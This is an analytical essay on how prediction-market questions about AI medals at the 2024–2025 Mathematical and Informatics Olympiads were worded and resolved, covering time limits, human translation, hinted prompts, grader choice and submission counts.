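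Van Doorn's written rules limited the time for checking a proof but not for finding one. A clarification dated January 1, 2025, more than five months after the contest, added that several days of computing might lead to a NO. Anyone who had bought YES based on the original wording had some reason to feel unfairly treated, although van Doorn handled the change about as openly as a question's creator can.

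Van Doorn might have had a firmer basis for his decision in the text. DeepMind says that AlphaProof kept training during the contest, on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself. A rule that the AI be trained before the IMO could exclude this if read strictly, but van Doorn didn't mention it when explaining his decision.

The ruling on time also mattered much more in van Doorn's market, where the 2024 option depended entirely on it, than in Forrest's. Another Olympiad would take place before Forrest's deadline, so a trader could agree with Forrest about 2024 and still hold YES. One trader defended a price of 94% by arguing that DeepMind had a year to improve the system and rent more computers.

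### How far over the limit?

Forrest's factor of 16 comes from dividing three days, or 72 hours, by the 4.5 hours of one session. Two other comparisons are just as natural. A contestant has three problems per session, which allows 1.5 hours each on average, and 72 hours is 48 times that. If DeepMind worked on all the problems at once, it took up to three days, which is only 8 times the nine hours allowed for the full contest. All three factors are far over the limit, so the ruling doesn't depend on which one Forrest chose.

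Whether the system earned a bronze medal within the time limit might have depended on how long each problem took. AlphaGeometry 2's 19-second solution was worth 7 points, and traders in Forrest's Manifold market put the bronze cutoff in many years at 14 to 16. Two more solutions within the limit would have brought the total to 21. The announcement doesn't give separate times for AlphaProof's three problems, so traders couldn't use it to rule out a bronze. But van Doorn was surely right that DeepMind would have liked to say its system finished in time, and the company would probably have mentioned a bronze medal earned within the limit.

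Wieser (2024) announced the result to Lean users on behalf of the AlphaProof team in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. In response, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether you can claim a silver medal if one problem took three days. He said the students would also have solved far more with that much time.

Medals are relative, which strengthens his remark. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, roughly the top 8% of contestants get gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. So 28 points was a silver score in 2024 only because of how well the students did in nine hours. With three days, the cutoffs would have been higher, so DeepMind was comparing a score from one kind of exam with cutoffs from another.

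Wieser replied that there were presumably other requirements for a medal, such as being human and under 20. He was joking, but no AI can satisfy every rule of the IMO, so anyone writing a question like this has to drop some of them. The cutoffs would mean much the same without the age limit, but dropping the time limit changes what they measure.

Time matters less if the question is whether an AI can prove hard theorems. Buzzard noted in the same discussion that research mathematicians can take months or years to make an advance. Three days is quick by that standard, especially for a problem that nearly every contestant failed to solve. The 2024 result could reasonably have counted in a question about theorem proving, but both of these markets were about medals, so I think both creators read them correctly.

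### Would a larger cluster have finished in time?

Van Doorn acknowledged that hours on a computer cluster are somewhat arbitrary. With enough extra machines, DeepMind might have finished in 9 hours, or 4.5. But he argued that DeepMind had no doubt already used a lot of computing power and would have loved to finish within the limit.

That is decent evidence that finishing in time wasn't easy in July 2024. We can't tell from it whether DeepMind had too few machines or whether more wouldn't have helped, which depends on how much of the work it could have split up.

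Searching for a proof is easy to divide among machines, because they can explore different steps without waiting for one another. The training during the contest is harder to divide. Google DeepMind says that AlphaProof generated variations on a problem and learned from proofs of them until it could solve the original. Many machines can attempt variations at the same time, but the system has to find a proof before it can learn from it, and later attempts benefit only after it has learned.

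A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much a few sequential steps matter. Suppose that a fraction *s* of a 72-hour run has to happen in sequence, and that *N* times as many machines share the rest equally. The run then takes

72 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) hours.

If none of the work has to happen in sequence, 16 times as many machines would cut the 72-hour run to 4.5 hours. If 5% of the work does, those steps take 3.6 hours, and the other 68.4 hours of work must fit into the remaining 0.9, which requires 76 times as many machines. At 6.25%, the sequential steps take the full 4.5 hours, so no cluster is big enough. The traders didn't know the fraction for AlphaProof, so they couldn't tell whether a larger cluster would have finished in time.

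Even if the AI would have succeeded under different conditions, the market questions were about what an AI had achieved, just as a student gets no points for a problem they would have solved with a faster pen.

The argument about clusters does expose a weakness in the time limit. Suppose one laboratory runs 100 machines for 72 hours and another runs 1,600 identical machines for 4.5 hours. Both use 7,200 machine-hours, at about the same cost, but only the second meets the limit. The limit restricts a student's total thinking but only a laboratory's thinking per machine, so it favors laboratories with the most hardware.

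In the discussion that Wieser started, Luigi Massacci, one of the Lean experts credited in DeepMind's announcement, made the related point that Google can do far more computing in a given number of hours than a mathematician with a laptop. Myers listed results "with time and compute limits" among the things still to be done. A question writer who wants to limit effort therefore needs to cap computing or cost as well as time, whereas Forrest and van Doorn ruled only on time.

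### Who supplied the answer to problem 6?

One trader in Forrest's thread thought the translation was a much bigger problem than Forrest did, because it seemed to have given away part of a solution. Problem 6 concerns functions that turn rational numbers (fractions and whole numbers) into rational numbers. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives it, a function *f* is "aquaesulian" if, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

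*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

Contestants had to show that there is a number *c* such that, for every such function, the sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values over all rational *r*, and find the smallest possible *c*. The answer is 2. The statement of DeepMind's published Lean theorem includes the 2, and the trader objected that finding this number was part of the problem.

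Knowing the number helps a contestant. The simplest aquaesulian function is *f*(*x*) = *x*, for which the sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes only one value, 0, so a contestant might guess that *c* = 1 and waste an hour trying to prove it. A less obvious example is *f*(*x*) = 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down to a whole number. With *r* = 1 the sum is 1 + (−1) = 0, but with *r* = ½ it is −½ + (−1½) = −2. Someone who knows that the answer is 2 knows to look for a function like this and not to look for a third value.

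But the trader had mistaken the finished theorem for AlphaProof's input. In its announcement, DeepMind says that AlphaProof solved its three problems by "determining the answer and proving it was correct". In the acknowledgments, it credits two researchers with leading work on systems for "final answer determination". On the day of the announcement, a Lean user named Floris van Doorn, presumably the market's creator, asked what input AlphaProof had received, and wrote out problem 1 with a blank in place of the answer. Wieser confirmed that AlphaProof had received the problem in that form, and added that the team had taken technical precautions about what AlphaProof could put in the blank.

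In remarks that a commenter quotes in *AI achieves silver medal standard*, Gowers says that the system "wasn't told what to prove". He says it generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, and ruled out lots of them with simple counterexamples. So according to both DeepMind and a grader, the system supplied the 2. Van Doorn's example was problem 1, but DeepMind's statement covers all three problems.

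Another trader objected that this works only when the answer is easy to guess, such as "all even integers" or 2. That's a fair concern about whether the method would work on other problems, since a few hundred guesses could easily miss a complicated formula. But it isn't a reason to discount the score, because students also guess answers from small cases, and the system still had to prove its guess.

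Who filled in that blank could change the score substantially. Problems 1 and 2 also ask for an answer, since both begin with "Determine all" in the International Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 Problems* (2024). Epoch AI notes that a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points. If people had supplied all three answers, the smallest sensible correction would be to deduct 3 points, leaving 25. But if AlphaProof couldn't have found the proofs without being told the answers, it would have earned almost nothing on those problems, leaving a total close to AlphaGeometry 2's 7 points. Buzzard said that if DeepMind had provided the answers, he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

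### What the human translators contributed

People still wrote the Lean version of each question, and it isn't obvious whether this counts as help. Students rely on translators too. Myers mentions in *IMO Lean formalization conventions* that contestants may receive the problems in up to three natural languages. Nobody thinks a Japanese student cheats by reading them in Japanese, which is a good argument for Forrest's view that the translation into Lean was acceptable.

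Translating into Lean involves more decisions, however, such as whether to represent a "positive integer" as its own type or as an ordinary number with a separate condition that it be positive. Some choices are easier to work with than others. Myers reports that for the 2024 problems, DeepMind put definitions such as "aquaesulian" inside the theorem as assumptions. He considers this artificial and would rather require AI systems to handle separate definitions. He also warns that the results of a contest may be biased if every entrant writes its own Lean statements. DeepMind was the only entrant here, and it wrote its own.

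The translators also protected the system from misreading a question. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given, so an AI that mistranslates the original English can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem and score nothing.

DeepMind already had a version of its Gemini model that translated problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training. A mistranslated problem can still be a useful training exercise, but in the contest it could mean losing a solution. One trader in Forrest's thread suggested that DeepMind translated by hand because the IMO comes only once a year and it didn't want to take any chances. If, for example, an automatic translator got each problem right 95% of the time, it would get all four of the solved problems right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Human translation would then have removed a 19% chance of losing at least one solution.

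The translators probably gave AlphaProof no mathematical hints, but they did work out exactly what each question meant, which is a part of the task that students do for themselves. This help seems minor enough to allow in a market about earning a medal score, but a question about *unassisted* completion should be stricter. People did this work after seeing the problems but before the system began, so a rule that bans only help during the run would not cover it. The question writer could rule it out by requiring that the system receive only the official wording.

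Developers can also have another program do the translation. In the later paper *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Gemini translates geometry problems into AlphaGeometry2's own language. The translator is then part of the scaffold, and its mistakes count against the system.

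## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, its graders and hinted prompts

In 2024, AlphaProof had needed up to three days and a human translator. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had read the official wording of that year's IMO problems, kept to the students' time limit and written its proofs in ordinary language. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. These results removed the objections Forrest and van Doorn had raised a year earlier, but forecasting questions about an AI winning gold still got different answers because their conditions also covered who could use the system, who had to certify the win, and what the people running the model could know about the problems.

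### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result on July 19. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the conditions: two 4.5-hour sessions, the official problem statements, and no tools or internet. The model was experimental, and OpenAI didn't plan to release it for several months. It solved the first five problems and produced no solution to the sixth. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently, and OpenAI finalized a score only when all three agreed.

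Google DeepMind followed on Monday with the same score on the same five problems, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Its model explored several lines of reasoning at once and combined them. Google said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google (2025) that it had further trained this version on theorem proving, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added "general hints and tips" on IMO problems to its instructions.

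The IMO coordinators who mark the students' papers independently graded Google's model too, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects statements from both companies, including one in which OpenAI's Noam Brown explains why his company hadn't taken part. The IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean about two months earlier, but OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version.

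The choice of graders mattered because both models got exactly the minimum score for gold. If a stricter panel had taken one point off any of OpenAI's five proofs, the total would have been 34, a silver. One commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* suspected that fairer judges might have taken off a point. The proofs were also oddly written. Ernest Davis, a former competitor, compared them to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. But OpenAI published them, so anyone could look for mistakes, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that someone would have spotted one serious enough to lose a point. That post appeared within about a week of the proofs, which left little time to find mistakes, although mathematicians can still check them.

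Even the best graders can't tell from a finished proof how many computers worked on it or how many earlier attempts failed, so outsiders had to rely on both companies' accounts of how they ran their models.

The mathematician Terence Tao made this point by imagining changes to the students' contest. The team leader might give the students several days per question, rewrite the questions for them, let them work together, steer them away from unpromising approaches, submit only the best of their six answers, or quietly withdraw if nobody did well. The students would still write every solution, but a team that couldn't reliably reach bronze under normal conditions might reliably reach gold with some of these changes. Tao said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results unless the developers had disclosed their methods before the contest.

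The companies' descriptions rule out extra time and rewritten questions, but leave open how many copies of each model worked on a problem and whether either company would have announced a failure. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that running many copies in parallel is fair because AI systems can do that in the real world. That is a good argument if the question is what AI can do, but a less convincing one if the question is whether the model competed on the students' terms.

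### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The best-known question about an IMO gold came from a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In February 2022, Christiano published their probabilities that an AI would win gold by the 2025 contest. His was 8% and Yudkowsky's at least 16%. A user called Austin turned this into the Manifold question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which about 2,900 traders had joined by July 2025. The question would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

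Christiano and Yudkowsky had made slightly different predictions. Christiano's was about an AI built before the contest and working under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition for AI systems. The Grand Challenge also required developers to release their code publicly before the first day. Yudkowsky considered this a foolish obstacle, so he restated his prediction as the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". A system finished in October that then solved July's problems might satisfy Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's. Austin said on Manifold that he would let the two men confer if they disagreed, but that one confirmation would be enough for YES, so in effect the looser standard would apply.

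In early 2025, traders argued about whether to count systems built after a contest. AdamK proposed testing o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, on the 2024 problems instead of waiting for July. He thought a gold score should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen those problems. Eric Neyman, who bought M10,000 of NO during the discussion, disagreed. He thought the market would clearly have to resolve NO if o3-mini won gold on the 2024 problems but no AI built before the 2025 contest won gold on the 2025 problems. In that case, no AI would have won gold at a contest held after it was built.

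Another trader added that a model trained after a contest could have the questions and answers in its training data. Christiano replied on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest and consider only an AI built before it.

His ruling guards against more than contaminated training data. Developers who have read the problems can choose whichever version of their system suits them, even if no version has ever seen the problems. By July 12, Christiano had posted much more detailed rules, which covered this and most of the disputes from 2024:

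- Before July 15, someone had to have written the software and chosen the version and settings for the attempt, and the computers had to exist. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. If a company wouldn't give the time and its design seemed to benefit from huge amounts of computing, Christiano would assume that it had gone over.
- The AI could write many candidate proofs but had to pick one to submit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the one that won.
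- People could translate the questions into a formal language, provided the translation wouldn't help a human contestant. If a problem asked for an answer, the AI had to find it.
- Only complete solutions counted. A company could grade its own proofs as long as its conclusion looked defensible to Christiano, who didn't want to argue about 6 points versus 7.

Christiano also explained how he would handle incomplete timings. If a company reported that its AI solved one of the second day's problems almost instantly and another in two hours, but didn't say how long it spent on the third, he would assume that the AI had divided its time equally between the two harder problems, giving each 2.25 hours. The two-hour solution would count, but a three-hour solution wouldn't unless the system had an explicit method for dividing its time differently.

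These criteria are unusually good, and traders could read them before the contest, unlike van Doorn's clarification about computing time. A single company couldn't make a hundred attempts, but a hundred companies could make one each, and any success would settle the bet. This may look inconsistent, since the chance of a lucky win could be just as high either way, but a single company with a hundred tries would be hiding its failures, while separate companies would at least have to commit their own computers and choose a system in advance.

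OpenAI's result seems to meet Christiano's conditions. Within days of the contest, the company reported five complete solutions produced under the right time limit, and Christiano had promised to give attempts made soon after the contest the benefit of the doubt about adjustments. The choice of graders matters less because he tolerated some lost points, so a total of 34 might still have satisfied him. Google's result has the added support of the IMO's coordinators.

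Yudkowsky had earlier told traders on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up for the market to use. The price rose from 45% on July 12 to about 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A trader who had bet on gold later reported a profit and a place in the market's ranking, which suggests that Austin resolved the market YES. The stored copies of the page don't show that resolution or a formal concession by Christiano.

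Some copies carry the label "resolved Dec 9" and the result N/A. The date is almost certainly December 9, 2024, because Manifold already displayed the label in April 2025, so it doesn't indicate a cancellation months after the contest. The label seems to belong to a parallel version of the market that used a separate sweepstakes currency. When a trader asked why that version had closed, someone who seems to have worked for Manifold replied that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes market. The play-money version kept the same criteria and stayed open.

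Christiano also correctly thought an AI was unlikely to solve the hardest problem, giving it a 4% chance. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with exceptions for certain topics. The exceptions didn't apply in 2025 because problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. So the answer to a question about gold depends partly on which problems the organizers choose.

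### Other questions about the same gold

Some traders disliked a market that depended on two people's opinions. One recommended Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, by a user called jack, as closer to the spirit of whether AI could do the IMO. Under its rules, the AI had the same 4.5 hours per day as the students but could use unlimited computing in that time. The AI could use ordinary or formal language, but it couldn't search the internet or see the problems in advance. Reliable publications had to report the result by August 20, 2025.

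jack's rules are clear about time but leave two gaps. They don't require the developer to finish the system before the contest. As traders pointed out on Manifold, a company could therefore make small changes that suited the problems, or try many versions until one won by chance, and the public would have no way to check.

The rules also don't specify the number of attempts. When one trader asked whether the AI got a single submission per problem, another answered that a system writing formal proofs could make a billion attempts, because a program like Lean can pick out a correct one, but that a system writing ordinary proofs would get only one, because nobody would grade ten. This distinction is sensible, but it was only a trader's opinion.

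jack's market stood at 38% on July 9. The reports from OpenAI and Google seem to satisfy every written rule, so it should have resolved YES, although the stored copies all predate the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which covered several subjects, had already resolved its mathematics option YES by July 22.

Polymarket, a real-money betting site, also had a contract on whether any AI would win an IMO gold medal by the end of 2025. But its text, as displayed by the data site Struct, required either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO) Prize to show that an AI had won. The Grand Challenge required public code, and a Manifold trader described the AIMO entries as open-source efforts. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so neither company's result was likely to count. Trading on the contract totaled about $1 million,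 and the last recorded trades priced No at 99.9 cents.

The difference was visible in prices before the contest. A trader in jack's market noticed that an AI's chance was priced at about 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold, and another guessed, sensibly, that the real-money markets were about open-source systems. Anyone who missed this would have seen an apparent arbitrage in buying Yes on Polymarket and NO in jack's market, each at 0.30, but both bets would lose if Polymarket settled at No and jack's market at YES. Nobody could have made exactly this trade, because one market used dollars and the other used mana, but two real-money markets with these wordings would have carried the same risk.

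Polymarket reused the same two sources for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows Yes trading at 82 cents on June 12, 2026, in a much smaller market. Those traders may have expected an open system to win or assumed that another private gold would count.

Two Metaculus questions set conditions on access to the model. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open on October 1, 2025, more than two months after the companies' announcements. *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had only 15 forecasters, whose middle 50% of probability ran from June 2025 to August 2026. Public availability can be hard to judge. Google said it would give "a version" of its model to trusted testers and then to subscribers of its most expensive plan, so a resolver might have to decide whether that version was the one that won gold.

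| Question | Condition that mattered | Outcome or latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet (Manifold) | Either man acknowledges success | Apparently YES |
| jack (Manifold) | Students' time limits, unlimited computing | 38% on July 9, 2025; rules imply YES, resolution unconfirmed |
| Several Olympiads (Manifold) | Gold by the end of 2025 | YES by July 22, 2025 |
| Polymarket | Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a win | No at 99.9 cents in the last recorded trades; settlement unconfirmed |
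| Metaculus, open-source AI | Open-source system | Open on October 1, 2025; estimate August 15, 2026 |
| Metaculus, publicly available LLM | Public availability | No resolution recorded; last known median November 21, 2025 |

### Lovre's market and the hints

A user called Lovre asked whether the public could do the same with models it already had. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required an AI that at least some outsiders could use before the contest, and credible evidence that people unaffiliated with its developer had used it to produce gold-winning solutions. In February 2025, Lovre clarified that a model in outside safety testing would count but an internal tool like AlphaProof wouldn't. The rule was meant to minimize how much information could flow from the IMO to the model, since a developer can't have trained a model on problems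 that didn't yet exist when outsiders got access to it.

The two companies' gold-winning models were private, so they didn't qualify. Lovre resolved the market NO on July 29, citing an evaluation by MathArena. It had tested publicly accessible models on the 2025 problems and found that none came close to gold.

A trader called placebo_username asked about a paper by Huang and Yang that seemed to show the opposite, now titled *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their pipeline is a scaffold in which a model drafts a proof, checks it for errors and revises it. The July version used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been publicly available for months, and reported correct solutions to five of the six problems. The market's description didn't prohibit this, but Lovre rejected the result because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one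 solution 20 times.

The complaint about sampling is weak on its own, because the MathArena scores that Huang and Yang use for comparison come from selecting the best of 32 candidate solutions, and Christiano's rules also let an AI choose among many drafts. Who chooses matters more. Twenty attempts are more likely than one to include a correct proof, but someone has to recognize it. Picking the proof is part of the model's performance only if the model does it, so a mathematician who knows the solution and picks the proof has done some of the work.

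It isn't entirely clear which of these happened in July. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes a reply, apparently from the paper's authors, saying that they had carefully checked the solutions and that a non-mathematician would find it hard to get the same score. They also call their prompts very general and promise to release an automatic version soon. They may only have been confirming finished proofs, but the remark about non-mathematicians suggests that expertise had helped at some point. Another person quoted there complained that the paper only outlined the extra steps.

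The complaint about hints is stronger, because hints written after the solutions are public can include information from them. Even a hint as mild as "try induction" may save a lot of work. Every contestant knows induction and perhaps ten other standard methods, but only someone who has seen a solution can be sure which one to recommend. Researchers could instead have the scaffold try each of these methods on every problem, which would take about ten times as much compute. Google's "general hints and tips" seem much less troubling, provided the company wrote them before it saw the problems, as Christiano's rules would require.

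Information can leak into a prompt that contains no hint. Suppose researchers try 50 general-purpose prompts on the 2025 problems and publish the one with which the model solves five. The prompt doesn't mention the problems, but the researchers used the known solutions to select it. Lovre compared this to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries one analysis after another until a result looks significant. As an extreme case, Lovre described a prompt that would get any model a perfect score by giving it the solutions and asking it to repeat them.

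Huang and Yang revised the paper in October 2025. The new version describes a general prompt and reports that the same pipeline solved five problems with each of three models. They report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 points out of 42, so the pipeline presumably earned one point on problem 6.

| Model | Score without the pipeline | Approximate points out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
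| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 13 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 16 |

This answers part of Lovre's criticism, because a trick that exploited one model's quirks probably wouldn't work on all three. But the three models faced the same six problems, and the researchers had months to improve the pipeline after the solutions came out, so the result can't show that the pipeline would work on new problems. OpenAI also released GPT-5 after the contest, so the GPT-5 run couldn't have counted for Lovre's market.

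Lovre thought prompting rarely closes a gap this large unless the prompt's writer knows the solutions. I find that too confident. In the PokéAgent Challenge, a scaffold took models from almost no progress to finishing the task. Scores without a pipeline also vary. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* gives Grok 4 only 11.9% on the same contest, or 5 points instead of 9. A gain from 13 points to 36 could come from better checking, leaked information or both, and we can't tell which from the 2025 problems.

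The NO was still defensible. Lovre had explained months earlier that the market was meant to keep information about the IMO away from the model, and hints work against that purpose. But under the market's description, he was also supposed to seek community consensus if it wasn't clear whether a solution counted. Lovre called the answer clear and resolved the market just over a week after the contest, although placebo_username suggested leaving time for people to try clever prompts on older models. Traders elsewhere expected a similar result. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* allowed attempts after the problems came out, but stood at 6% on August 16.

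Lovre offered a fair way to settle the argument. If someone found a prompting strategy that won gold on the 2025 problems with the models then available, and exactly the same strategy won gold or nearly gold on the 2026 problems with those models, Lovre would admit the mistake and pay every YES bettor twice what they would have won. Nobody could have tailored the prompts to the 2026 problems, so the test would remove the main source of doubt. But the old models would have to remain available for a year, and with only six problems, luck could affect the result and people could still argue about what counts as "near-gold". Nobody takes up the offer in the stored copy of the thread.

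## The Informatics Olympiad question and the number of attempts

The criteria for the IMO markets were often vague about how many attempts an AI could make. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, explicitly limits submissions to 50 per problem. In 2024, an OpenAI system won no medal under that limit, but it would have reached gold with a limit of 10,000.

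The IOI gives contestants three problems and five hours on each of two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, and a program earns credit for every subtask whose tests it passes, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn points. Medals go to about the same shares of contestants as at the IMO.

### What counted as a gold medal

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), number 12467 on the site, attracted about 40 forecasters. The user jack, who also ran one of the IMO markets, opened yes/no versions with different deadlines, such as Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* before 2025. AdamK quoted the Metaculus criteria in the comments there:

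- The AI had five hours for each set of three problems and could use unlimited computing in that time.
- It could submit up to 50 solutions and see limited feedback, such as "time limit exceeded".
- It couldn't use the internet.
- It couldn't have seen the problems before the test, for example in its training data, and this had to be "reasonably verifiable".
- The problems had to come from the most recent IOI at the time of the test.
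- The other contest rules applied unless they were obviously unsuitable for a program, such as a rule requiring contestants to shake hands with the jury. Metaculus would decide doubtful cases.

jack had originally required the AI to be public before the contest. He dropped this condition, banned training data from the contest instead, and offered to compensate anyone who had traded before the change and wanted to reverse the trade. Without that change, a model that came out after the contest could not have won the market.

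### 213 points or 362

OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming. It worked under the students' conditions and scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. According to *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), the cutoffs that year were 217 for bronze, 289 for silver and 360 for gold, so o1-ioi missed bronze by four points.

According to OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system generated 10,000 candidate programs, grouped and ranked them, then submitted up to 50 per problem. An announcement quoted by sberens, a user of the programming site Codeforces, says the ranking used the contest's public tests, model-written tests and a scoring function that OpenAI had trained. OpenAI also calculated what the system would have scored under other conditions.

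| System | Submissions per problem | How it chose them | Score | Medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average | None |
| o1-ioi, live entry | 50 | Hand-built strategy | 213 | None |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 | Gold |
| o3, tested later | 50 | Most computing used, out of 1,024 | 395.64 | Gold |

To succeed with 50 submissions, a system has to write a correct program and then pick it out from the wrong ones. Suppose 20 of its 10,000 candidates for a problem are correct. If it submits 50 at random, it has just under a 10% chance of including a correct one. If it first discards 90% of the wrong programs without losing any correct ones, the chance rises to about 64%. If it can submit all 10,000, it is certain to succeed, even if it cannot tell which programs are correct.

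With 10,000 submissions, the contest's own judging software therefore selects among the programs. A student couldn't use it this way, because submitting 10,000 programs for each of three problems in five hours would mean submitting one every 0.6 seconds.

Partial credit makes extra submissions more useful because a program can gain points without solving the whole problem. On the problem Message, for example, one of o1-ioi's programs earned 79.64 points, with full marks on the first subtask and partial credit on the second.

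The rules clearly excluded the score of 362.14, which was two points above the gold cutoff. When a trader called Lorec asked on Manifold about a method that apparently relied on many more than 50 submissions, another user pointed to the limit of 50. If jack had required only that the AI finish within the students' time limit, traders could have argued for months about whether the score counted.

### Does hand-built selection count as human help?

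The selection strategy raised o1-ioi's score by 57 points over random selection. OpenAI's engineers designed the strategy, which the paper calls "hand-crafted", before the contest, so it was preparation rather than help during the run. Neither Metaculus nor jack prohibited it, and students also prepare a plan for using their submissions, often with a coach.

A student still has to carry out the plan, though, whereas in o1-ioi some of the judgment about which programs looked correct came from engineers who knew how the IOI awards points. The 213 points are therefore a fair score for the whole system, but not a measure of what the model could do by itself. The distinction didn't affect the Metaculus question, since neither 156 nor 213 was enough for a medal.

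It matters even less for o3, the later model. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing. A person chose that rule too, but it draws on almost no knowledge of programming. The paper concludes that general training has overtaken specialized strategies.

That conclusion seems right for OpenAI's strongest models, but selection still helped weaker ones. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a method much like o1-ioi's on the 2025 problems. They generated many programs, grouped them by behavior, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. With this scaffold, gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, reached a gold-medal score.

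### Did o3 meet the Metaculus criteria?

Metaculus resolved its question to February 3, 2025, earlier than forecasters had expected. On December 21, 2024, their median was February 25, 2026, and they put only a 25% chance on a date before March 26, 2025. The reasoning behind the resolution is not known, but the o3 result is the obvious basis, and most of the criteria are easy to check.

o3 scored about 35 points more than it needed for gold. It also kept to 50 submissions per problem. The Metaculus text said only "up to 50 solutions", which a very literal reader might take as a limit for the whole contest, but the official rules allow 50 for each problem.

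OpenAI tested o3 after the contest. The criteria allowed this because they required an "IOI test" from the most recent contest, and the 2024 problems were the most recent until the next IOI began on July 27, 2025. A commenter in the Manifold thread had explained that "competes" didn't mean literally entering, and that a new AI could still win gold on the 2024 problems that December.

It takes more inference to tell whether o3 met the time limit. The paper says o3 won gold without "relaxed constraints", and those constraints presumably include the limit of five hours per day. Its discussion of speed is about programming contests on Codeforces, where OpenAI says o3 solved problems quickly compared with humans. It also points out that separate attempts can run at the same time, so on a large enough cluster all of them together take barely longer than the slowest one. Since Metaculus set no limit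 on computing, o3's 1,024 attempts per problem could all fit into five hours if each one could on its own.

Judging whether the rule against prior access was met depends mostly on OpenAI's word. The company says that o3's training data ended before the contest and that it checked for contamination. The check is sensible, but outsiders can't repeat it without the training data. A member of the IOI's technical committee hosted the portal through which o1-ioi submitted its programs for the live entry, whereas OpenAI ran the o3 test itself.

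OpenAI could also choose the version of o3 and the selection rule after the problems were public, which Christiano's conditions for the IMO would have ruled out. If it tried several rules and reported the best result, the score of 395.64 would be somewhat inflated. But the Metaculus criteria did not require the developer to fix these choices in advance, and the 35-point margin allows for some inflation. Resolving the question based on o3 was reasonable, provided Metaculus was willing to treat a developer's own report as "reasonably verifiable".

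The exact date is harder to defend. Metaculus had asked when an AI would compete well enough, and the commenter on Manifold took this to mean the date of the evaluation. February 3 was presumably the date of the paper, and OpenAI must have run the test earlier. If it ran it in December, the answer should have been a date in 2024.

That could have reversed the outcome of one of jack's markets, which had a deadline of January 1, 2025 and resolved NO that day. One trader had expected OpenAI to release o3 in time for an outsider to test it, and he sold his shares because it hadn't. He may have been right that an AI would win gold before the deadline, but only OpenAI could have known.

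### Taking the answer from Metaculus

jack's markets listed their own rules, but each would resolve YES if the Metaculus question resolved to a date before its deadline. This deferral spared jack from having to judge the o3 result, and it meant that markets with different deadlines couldn't resolve on contradictory readings of the same rule. But traders had to forecast Metaculus' decision as well as AI progress, and jack didn't say what would happen if Metaculus annulled its question.

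The Manifold traders were slow to react. On February 23, 2025, almost three weeks after the date Metaculus later gave as its answer, the Manifold market with a 2026 deadline stood at 87%. On April 12, the one with a 2027 deadline was still at 86%. Some of the doubt may have been about whether Metaculus would accept a test conducted by the developer. But the commenter who posted the paper in the 2026 market said that apparently nobody on Manifold had noticed until then. That market resolved YES on April 18.

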